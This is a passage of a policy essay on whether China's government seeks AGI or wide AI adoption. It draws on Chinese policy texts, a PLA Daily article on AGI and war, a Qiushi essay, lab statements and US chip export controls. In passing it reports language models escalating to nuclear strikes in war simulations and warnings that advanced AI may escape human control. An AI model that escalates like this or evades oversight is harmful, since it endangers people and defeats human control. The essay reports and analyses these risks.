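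The context often shows which meaning is intended. A contrast with specialized AI points to the general-purpose reading, and a mention of superintelligence or human-level ability points to AGI. Where the context doesn't help, the term shouldn't count as evidence for either view. Even a clear reference to AGI would show only that Beijing wants the technology, not that it thinks whoever gets it first will keep the lead.

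### The bet on wide use

The best evidence for the majority view is the AI Plus policy. In its August 2025 action plan, the State Council set a target of 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, counting AI agents, smart devices and similar applications. Because these targets are for use, companies can help meet them with fairly ordinary models, and China does not need to have the best model to reach them.

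Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has argued most directly that Beijing is pursuing the wide use of AI rather than AGI. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Chan observed that Chinese and American policymakers see similar stakes in quantum computing, fusion and space, and found it puzzling that they differ so much on AI. Both governments consider AI extremely important, but Beijing seems not to care about a race to AGI. Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI, and the April 2025 Politburo readout did not mention it at all. Two months later, Chan told a committee of the US Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful tool. Chan's explanation is that Beijing sees AI as a technology like electricity, which makes every industry more productive and which no single country can keep to itself. Xi compared AI with electricity and the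 internet in July 2026, which supports this explanation.

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, makes a Chinese argument for the same strategy. He does not speak for policymakers, but his ideas may reach them because he often exchanges views with officials at the state planning agency and the foreign ministry. In a September 2025 essay, translated as *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the American approach to a Daoist's search for immortality. He says Americans expect a large model to reach sudden enlightenment, improve itself at an accelerating pace and then crush any less advanced rival. In his account, they hope to win the whole competition by getting there first and fear that China will do so instead.

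This accurately summarizes sense (c), which Di rejects. He suspects that AI's abilities will keep approaching the "singularity" without ever reaching it. He compares Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who gets better at particular trades, and he wants it in mines, ports, hospitals "and even battlefields". One of his examples is a factory's robot café, which can make a thousand drinks a day. He thinks American investors are inflating a bubble that will burst before 2031.

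Di's plan for using AI abroad is much more aggressive than the café suggests. He wants China to offer developing countries cheap, open models, backed by state subsidies and diplomatic pressure, and to accept losses if necessary to gain market share. He compares this to Mao's civil war strategy of taking the countryside before the cities. The plan aims at national power, sense (b), and works only if the leading American model doesn't make all the others irrelevant.

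Di's evidence about coding now looks dated. He wrote in 2025 that some firms had found AI less efficient at coding than traditional programmers. According to Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, a year later Liu Shengyu, who writes specialized low-level code at DeepSeek, expected AI to match Liu's own work within six to twelve months. This makes Di's suggestion that superintelligence is a comforting story for American investors look weaker, though it doesn't refute his forecast about the singularity.

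Su and Jia, who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticize sense (c) on different grounds. They think the common comparison between AI and nuclear weapons hides real differences in how the two technologies work and what they do. The comparison fits the idea of a clear finishing line, since a country either has a bomb or doesn't. They also warn that treating the rivalry as a second Cold War leaves out everyone except China and the United States.

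### Evidence that may be missing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University reached a conclusion close to Chan's in June 2025. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he found little evidence that the Chinese state was directing an AGI effort from the top, and argued that the story of a race served Western companies. Those companies did promote it. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The companies' interest in the claim is a reason to check it more than a reason to reject it, since it could still be true.

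Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. This matters because a government that expected AGI to decide wars would have good reason to work on it in secret. A large programme would be hard to hide completely, since it would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and many of the few thousand specialists whom the companies also want. A small programme, or a quiet arrangement with a private laboratory, could easily go unnoticed.

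The AI Plus targets don't settle the question either, because wide use may be a route to AGI. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), describes AGI as a loop. Engineers first build a "brain", then give it hands and feet to act in the world, and it improves by learning from the results. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* calls this "AGI with Chinese characteristics". If Zhang is right, millions of robots and agents working in Chinese factories would supply experience from which AGI could learn, so a leader who wanted AGI might choose a policy much like AI Plus.

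The plan is still better read simply as a way to make the economy more productive. The State Council presented it that way, and the adoption targets fit that aim. But the targets don't prove that Beijing has decided against AGI.

### Johnson's case that AGI has become central

The best-known argument against the majority view is Matthew Johnson's, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025. He wrote that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy, and pointed to the growing use of the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in policy documents.

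The usual objection comes from the English translator of a *PLA Daily* article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, who published the translation with a long commentary on the online forum LessWrong. The translator complains that Johnson did not deal properly with the ambiguity of the term, and that much of his evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. This is a serious problem for Johnson because a document about spreading general-purpose AI supports the opposite of his conclusion, so adding more documents could weaken his case.

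The objection shows that Johnson has not proved his case, but he could still be right. Some officials may use the ambiguous term because they want both a good chatbot now and AGI later. A vague phrase also lets a ministry fund ambitious research without promising anything. Johnson's case would be stronger if it rested on official texts that explicitly describe human-level ability or a lasting advantage, and the best Chinese example comes from the military.

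### A general's article about AGI and war

*PLA Daily* published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" on 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration and a few days before DeepSeek became world news. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations wrote the article.

Hu's seniority gives the article more weight than a junior officer's speculation would have. He held the rank of major general and had led the design of the first big computer system that the PLA built for wargames. Xi signed the order for one of Hu's military awards, and Hu's recorded lectures on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform by 2020. But the piece was a signed article on page seven, in a long-running column on intelligentized warfare. The award Xi approved honoured Hu's service and is not evidence that he shares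 Hu's view of AGI.

#### More than an enabling tool

Rong and Hu begin by saying that many people see large models as only "enabling" technologies, which improve existing weapons without causing a military revolution and may disappoint as cyberweapons did. Chinese officials often use the same word, *funeng*, for what digital technology does for the economy, and the State Council later used it in the AI Plus plan.

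Rong and Hu reply that AGI is "entirely different". They say it would react faster than people and know more, which would make autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against. They consider it more important that AGI would speed up scientific and technological progress. This is one of the main arguments for sense (c) in the West, because a country whose machines do its research could improve all its weapons at once. Rong and Hu don't go on to say that the first country to do this would stay ahead.

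The paper spells the term out once in Chinese and then uses the English letters "AGI". The translator takes this to mean human-level AI, and the editor's note supports that reading by describing AGI as on a par with human intelligence. The paper itself is less consistent. Near the beginning it reports a view that today's large models "prefigure" AGI, and later it calls large language models a representative form of it. Some of what it says about AGI may therefore apply to systems that already exist.

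#### Striking first

Historians have argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength, so better intelligence might prevent some wars. Rong and Hu accept that AGI could reduce miscalculation, but they think it could also make leaders overconfident and willing to gamble. They add that if AGI favours the attacker, striking first may be the best defence.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Put victory at 1, defeat at 0 and continued peace at 0.9, and suppose that whoever attacks first wins 80 percent of the time. A government that attacks can expect 0.8. If it waits, and the chance that its enemy is about to attack is *p*, it can expect

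0.9 × (1 − *p*) + 0.2 × *p*.

Attacking looks better than waiting once *p* is above one in seven, or about 14 percent. If the attacker won only half the time, waiting would be better at any value of *p* below 100 percent. The danger in this example comes from the attacker's advantage. Each side's fear adds to it, because both governments can do the same calculation.

The argument is about who wins a war that has already become likely, so it belongs mostly to sense (a). Rong and Hu also write that AGI, unlike nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, would be easy to use and would spread quickly, even to small countries. This counts against sense (c), because a lead in such a technology would probably not last long. Elsewhere, though, they wonder whether a much weaker side would get any chance to act at all, so the article can be used to argue for or against sense (c).

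#### Deterrence and control

Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI could be the ultimate deterrent, a weapon so powerful that nobody dares to use it. They see a dilemma over who would control it. If people keep the authority to fire, the weapon can act only as fast as they do and loses much of its power to deter. Giving that authority to the machine would entrust human lives to something with no stake in them. Deterrence also depends on each side judging the other's strength correctly, and Rong and Hu expect governments to overestimate their rivals' AGI because they have so little experience of it.

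Rong and Hu support their worry with an experiment in which large language models ran simulated countries. All five models tended to escalate, and some launched nuclear weapons even when the researchers had told them to be neutral. Rong and Hu credit the experiment to Cornell University, which only hosted the website where the paper appeared. The researchers were at Stanford and other American institutions. Rong and Hu also quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. They argue that AI must stay under human control and match human values, but they don't explain how to ensure this if Hinton is right.

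#### The surprise attack

Rong and Hu end the article with two priorities, learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". The Chinese word for "surprise strike", *tuxi*, is a military term for a sudden attack. They mean an enemy using AGI to attack China, not just announcing a better model.

This text comes closer to sense (c) than any other prominent PLA text in the debate, because it treats an enemy with AGI as a threat that could come before China is ready. Its recommendations are modest by comparison. It calls for officers to understand AGI, study it closely and strengthen oversight, but not for a crash programme to build it. In the afterword, the editor, Ye Chaoyang, is more relaxed still, observing that whenever people think they have travelled 90 percent of the way in AI, they look back and find that they have barely passed 10 percent.

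The article does not seem to have started a debate. According to the translator, PLA writers in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models, buying equipment and linking AI to command networks, and nobody publicly took up its questions about deterrence and loss of control. Officers may have found AGI too remote to be useful, continued the discussion in classified journals, or learned that editors did not want more of it. Public texts can't show which explanation is right. The article shows that a respected Chinese general thought seriously about AGI in war and that the censors let him publish, but without a follow-up it is poor evidence of what the PLA plans to do.

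### An intelligence explosion in the Party's theory journal

Twenty-two months later, on 16 November 2026, a warning appeared in a more authoritative publication, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations during a *zhineng baofa*, and that this might even threaten human survival.

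*Zhineng baofa* raises the translation problem again. "Intelligence explosion" is the Western term for a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, but some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst", or a period of rapid progress. "Intelligence explosion" seems the right translation here because Qing Yuan had already written that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, and because goals that drift away from human intentions during rapid improvement are a standard part of the Western argument about an intelligence explosion.

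According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The warning appears to have been deliberate, because *Qiushi*'s website kept it in a shorter version of the essay published on 27 November.

Sheehan compares only the outlets, which doesn't make the essay a decision by the leadership. The warning is one sentence in a long essay that mostly covers unequal access to AI, slow international rule-making and the harm done by export controls. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. The essay also appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, when Beijing had a reason to look responsible about AI.

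The proposed remedies are mild for a danger of that size. Qing Yuan wants research on detecting risks, early-warning systems, red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but also wants room for industry to experiment and does not call for a slowdown. Qing Yuan says countries should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health, because the great powers trust each other too little to make progress on military AI. That may be a realistic way to start, but leaving military AI for later fits poorly with Qing Yuan's expectation that an intelligence explosion will come soon.

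An explosion of this kind would fit sense (c) poorly anyway, because if AI escapes everyone's control, the country that built it gets no lasting lead. The essay does weaken the claim that Chinese officials regard very advanced AI as American science fiction.

Other official texts from 2026 vary in how much alarm they express. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing's latest AI safety framework includes a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI that put social instability first and cyberattacks second. He did not mention human extinction, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026). Chen's job is to protect the Party from its enemies, so he would naturally rank threats to it first. According to CNA's *How China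 is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable.

Some Chinese experts distinguish AGI from superintelligence, which helps to explain this attitude. In an interview that China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described AGI as an information-processing tool at or near human level, with broad uses. He described superintelligence as closer to a living being, with thoughts that people could not follow. Zeng wants to put safety first and would rather go slowly. Someone who accepts this distinction can support AGI as a very good tool while fearing superintelligence.

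### What the laboratories want

Chinese AI companies are much more open about AGI than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that "our destination is AGI", and Zhang Peng has said that Z.ai exists to explore what AGI ultimately is. In *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan counts Liang and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions in an industry that mostly competes on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Chan attributes this focus partly to government policy and partly to the companies' constraints, above all a shortage of computing power. If the constraints matter more than policy, Chinese companies could look much more like American ones once they get more chips.

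By 2026, the discussion had moved on to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap after the American company Anthropic said that its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement. In November, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, considered it a critical path to AGI and also warned of risks to human oversight. Z.ai is aiming for a "fully self-training" system next. To the chief AI scientist at Tencent, recursive self-improvement is "a very plain idea".

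Self-improvement matters to sense (c) because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and both double the ability of their models every six months. The American models are always twice as good, and the Chinese laboratory reaches each level six months later. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three, then six weeks, and so on. After a little over eleven months, the American laboratory has finished four doublings, and its models are 16 times as good as when it started. The Chinese laboratory, which started from the same point six months later, has not finished its first doubling.

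Real progress could not keep accelerating like that for long, because experiments take time and chips are limited. The follower might also copy the leader's methods. Someone can therefore expect AI to help build better AI, as Tang does, without believing in a lasting lead. Believing in a lasting lead also requires believing that progress will keep accelerating and that others will be unable to copy it.

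jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have become "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not artificial superintelligence. This fits Zeng's distinction and the remark from Tencent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, similarly found that the heads of Chinese laboratories do not write the kind of long essays on existential risk that their American counterparts have been publishing since 2024. It is only an impression, though, and company leaders have reasons to be careful about what they predict in public.

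Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek was less careful in a personal blog post that spread widely in September 2026. Liu described AI research as a "cruel arms race" that nobody can leave, because other companies would build the same models anyway. Liu asked readers to imagine a world in which Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI "forever", and argued that everyone should have cheap and open access to the best models instead. So at least one researcher at a leading Chinese laboratory fears that a company could gain a permanent lead. Spreading the technology widely is also Beijing's policy, but Beijing has not given this fear as a reason.

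### Reactions to the American models of 2026

The strongest American models of 2026 should have been a good test of what Chinese officials believe, because a government that held sense (c) might have treated them as an emergency. The officials' public reactions were calmer and dealt more with American warnings about AI than with the models themselves.

When the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Later that month Xi visited Washington, where the White House announced a regular dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government agreed to slow development. A government racing to AGI would refuse to slow down, but so would one that was behind and suspected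 a trick.

Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, responded to the American warnings by wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kinds of risk that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Huawei sells AI chips, so faster development would be good for its business. Still, his remark shows how developers who trail the leaders can take a warning meant to slow the leaders as a sign that they themselves are behind.

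In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, an essay for a reading club, Zhou Li (2026) responded by comparing test results. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking. GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws. Zhou concluded that the gap was still narrowing, and stressed that the Chinese models were open and cost a fraction as much as their American equivalents.

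Zhou chose tests on which Chinese models did well, so the comparison favors them. But he treats fourth place at a low price as good news, which suggests that he sees AI as a product that countries sell and use rather than a race in which first place decides everything.

Foreign opinion has also become less settled. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026), who consulted a dozen experts in September, recalled that several AI experts had insisted "for a long time" that China was not AGI-pilled. That claim is now hard to make about the companies. It is more defensible for the government, whose plans still concentrate on adoption even though officials have begun to discuss the dangers of much stronger AI.

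### What would settle the dispute

Further interpretation of the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is unlikely to settle whether Beijing is pursuing AGI or the wide use of AI. Some other kinds of evidence would be much more useful, though each has a complication.

| Evidence | Would suggest a race to AGI | Would suggest a bet on wide use | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce chips | The state gives most of them to one or two leading laboratories | The state spreads them among industries and regions | Building and running models both take chips |
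| The best Chinese models | Beijing stops companies from releasing them openly | Companies keep releasing them, with official support | Beijing might restrict them to prevent hacking |
| Official documents | A definition of AGI as human-level AI, with a date and a responsible agency | More targets for adoption | A real AGI programme might be secret |
| PLA writing and exercises | Officers plan for an enemy with AGI | Officers keep to today's AI | Much of this would also be secret |

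An answer may come soonest from the second row. Chinese laboratories have released many of their best models openly, so anyone, including Americans, can download and adapt them. If Chinese leaders expected the best model to bring a lasting advantage, they probably wouldn't let laboratories give it away. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, laboratory leaders at the July conference in Shanghai said that the government was not pressing them to close their models. But press reports at the time suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models.

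A ban that covered only models that are good at hacking would look like ordinary security policy. But if it covered every model above a certain level of ability, and the state also moved chips to the companies that built them, the case for sense (c) would be much stronger than any official text has yet made it.

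## What reactions to US chip controls reveal

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese officials have since accused Washington of "containment", meaning a deliberate effort to hold back China's rise. Their response is a good test of how much they think AI matters, because parts of it have meant giving up money, leverage or computing power. Most surprisingly, after Washington agreed in December 2025 to let China buy one of Nvidia's better chips, Beijing kept most of them out.

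### Why the chips matter

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, while the model reads an enormous amount of text. Most of the work consists of multiplications that a machine can do at the same time, so developers use chips with thousands of small processors, fast memory and fast links to each other. A common rule of thumb is

number of calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text,

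where each piece is about the length of a short word. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion pieces needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Nvidia's H200 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so 10,000 H200s would finish in about 17 days. According to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The same job would take 10,000 H20s more than three months. A laboratory with weaker chips can still train the model, but it can try far fewer ideas in a year.

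The 2022 rules covered chips above certain levels of computing power and link speed. Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, and Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024. The Americans were fairly open about the purpose. The first aim that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists is to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, who traces the rules to a conclusion in the White House that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Chinese leaders could therefore conclude that the controls were aimed at AI without having a theory of their own about it.

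### What each reading predicts

Chinese complaints about the controls can be read in three ways, and each predicts different behavior.

| Reading | What Beijing should do if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Beijing thinks AI is decisive and the controls are an attempt to deny it | Put computing power ahead of other interests, buy every good chip on offer, and trade away a lot to get the controls lifted |
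| Beijing sees a wider effort to hold back its economy, with AI one part | Complain about tariffs, telecoms and market access in the same terms, build substitutes in many industries, and treat chips as one item in trade talks |
| "Containment" is mainly diplomatic and domestic messaging | Repeat the charge whether the American measure is large or small, and give up little to back it up |

The first reading covers two different beliefs. A government that sees AI as a source of national power (sense b) may expect the competition to last for decades, but one that believes whoever is first will gain a lasting lead (sense c), and that AGI is close, has a much stronger reason to want every available chip this year.

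### "Containment, encirclement and suppression"

The first official reactions were about trade. On 8 October 2022, a day after the rules came out, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. That December, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, a conventional step that was too slow to get Chinese laboratories any chips soon.

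Xi made the charge much broader on 6 March 2023, when he said that Western countries led by the United States had carried out all-round "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, and that this had created severe challenges for its development. Xi seldom criticizes the United States by name in public, so foreign commentators took the remark as a sign of real anger.

Xi was reviewing the previous five years, which included Trump's tariffs and the restrictions on Huawei as well as the chip rules, and he did not single out AI or chips. He was also speaking to political advisers from private business when the economy was weak, and he may have found it more comfortable to blame foreigners than to discuss the government's treatment of entrepreneurs. The remark is good evidence for the second reading and some evidence for the third. It supports the first only if Xi had AI especially in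 mind, which the published text doesn't indicate.

The ministries' later statements follow a formula. In Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused the United States of abusing export controls under the pretext of national security, harming Chinese companies and disrupting the global supply chain. The US guidance that prompted this complaint in June 2026 changed very little. According to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026), lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, since existing rules already kept the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms from freely buying advanced AI chips.

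In October 2026 Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. According to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the Commerce Ministry again complained about "overstretching the concept of national security". This order closed a market to Chinese companies but took no computing power away from China.

Officials thus used much the same language for a clarification, a lost market and the chip controls themselves, so the strength of the language is a poor guide to how much Beijing thinks is at stake. Diplomats everywhere reuse phrases, so the repetition doesn't make these officials insincere.

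### Minerals as leverage

China's responses hurt the United States more when they involved minerals. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and is a leading supplier of germanium and antimony. In August 2023 Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington extended its chip controls and added 140 entities to a blacklist, China's Commerce Ministry generally banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States.

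In October 2025 the ministry issued new controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers depend on, that targeted AI directly. Officials would review exports case by case if the buyer wanted the metals for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. This is the clearest evidence in the mineral measures that Beijing sees AI itself as something to deny a rival. But the new controls closely imitate the American ones, so they may show only that Beijing wanted a comparable way to apply pressure.

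Beijing soon gave up this leverage as part of a truce that also covered tariffs. After Xi met President Trump in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the new rare earth rules for a year, along with the 2024 ban. Beijing settled for a broad economic bargain, as the second reading predicts, whereas a government that put AI above everything else might have held out for the best chips.

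Three days before the suspension of the 2024 ban was due to end on 27 November 2026, the ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate clause, which bans such exports to American military users, stayed in force. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi of a research academy under the Commerce Ministry called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". But the first suspension lasted a year and the extension lasts two months, so Beijing will soon be able to threaten to restore the ban again.

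### Questions about the H20

By 2025 Beijing had also become less willing to buy American chips. The United States blocked sales of the H20 in April of that year and allowed them again in July. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China was not getting America's best chip, or its second or third best, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. His remarks gave Chinese officials a strong argument against buying.

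On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain whether the H20 chip contained "backdoors", hidden features that would let someone track or disable it remotely. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors.

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but it had good reason to ask, since members of Congress had proposed the tracking. The timing also suited Chinese chipmakers. In the following weeks, according to press reports, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and then told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

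Beijing's reaction to the H20 is weak evidence of how much it wants computing power, because the chip was deliberately limited. Officials could have rejected it while hoping for a better one.

### A better chip that Beijing held back

In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. According to Brookings, the conditions included a limit on exports to China of half the volume Nvidia sold in the United States, checks against military use, and a payment to the US government of 25 percent of the price. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, still thought China's leaders "can't believe their luck".

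Chinese officials limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips rather than welcoming access to them. RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* cites a January report that Beijing had told some companies to pause their H200 orders and would probably require them to buy Chinese AI chips. Officials then said that companies should buy H200s only when "necessary", such as for university laboratories. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* suggests that officials deliberately left "necessary" undefined so that they could relax the policy if Chinese models fell behind. Beijing also considered requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of the Chinese debate.

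Washington also contributed to the delay. The State Department held up licences in early February while it pushed for stricter terms, and US security reviews were still unfinished at the end of the month. The lack of imports in the first few months is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese preferences than it seems.

In July Beijing relaxed its position somewhat. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government was still deciding how many to allow. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described the change as a way to ease the shortage of chips for training frontier models while domestic makers improved their own. A week later an American official told Congress that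 exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips but that most had to stay outside mainland China. A company can train a model in a foreign data centre and use it at home, so the import limits may have reduced Chinese laboratories' computing power by less than it appears from the figures.

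AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If total approvals stay below 200,000, as an earlier report suggested, Beijing will let in fewer than a third as many chips as are sitting in Hong Kong.

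Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. These orders show what the companies need, but the Chinese government may not let them take delivery.

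### New rules in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close the overseas route by requiring licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and in some cases for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on China, said the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

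The next day, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's reluctance to import, pressure from Washington and Nvidia's caution could all have contributed.

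Chinese ministries responded to the American rule the same day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule coercion and accused Washington of suppressing "China's high-tech industries", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

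The official name of the American rule refers to "super intelligence technology", but both spokespeople talked about trade, supply chains and the rights of Chinese companies. Neither discussed whether the two countries were competing for superintelligence, or claimed that the rule would deprive China of it. Perhaps they avoided the subject because admitting that the controls hurt Chinese AI would encourage Washington. Still, nothing in their statements supports sense (c).

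A week later, after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, China extended the suspension of its mineral ban. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation. Beijing may still retaliate against the November rule, but its first concrete step was to maintain the truce.

### What Chinese experts think the controls are for

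Scholars are freer than spokespeople to explain what they think Washington wants. Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, compared the last three American administrations in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026). In Cai's account, Trump's first administration treated AI as one of several strategic technologies and mostly restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. Biden's administration asked what limits AI capability and tried to control every input, including chip design, memory and manufacturing tools. Trump's second administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards.

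Cai thinks all three shared the premise that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI. This resembles the first reading, since it puts AI near the centre of American policy. But Cai's history begins with Huawei and telecommunications, before large language models existed, and ends with a struggle over markets. That is closer to the second reading, in which a dispute that began over other issues now centres on AI.

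Cai also doubts that pressure has made China stronger, a claim Chinese state media often make. *Global Times* ran an article in June 2026 under the headline "Higher walls, stronger innovation". Cai agrees that the controls failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier, but writes that a beneficial effect is "not automatic". If Chinese companies respond with duplicate projects and poor substitutes, the controls could make the gap permanent. Cai expects higher costs first, then substitution, and improved ability only after a long time, if at all.

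Other Chinese experts think the controls matter less than Americans claim because most uses of AI don't need the best chips. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, as saying that "many inference tasks don't need high-end chips at all". Inference means running a model after it has been trained.

Xiang gave the example of a robot that uses a small model for movement and a larger one only for harder tasks. But he acknowledged that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware. If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, it can tolerate the controls more easily than a government that wants the world's best model.

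Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specializes in export controls, was less relaxed and told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to fill China's computing gap soon. ETO describes a similar Chinese argument for buying H200s, which is that Chinese companies have enough ideas and engineers but lack computing power at scale.

### How Chinese engineers measure the gap

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American computing power was perhaps 10 to 100 times China's. He said that OpenAI could devote much of its computing power to research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its supply to serve customers. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. At the same event, Tang Jie of Z.ai, another Chinese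 model developer, said that the gap might be widening.

In 2024, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He thought they needed twice as much because their models and training methods were less efficient, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money.

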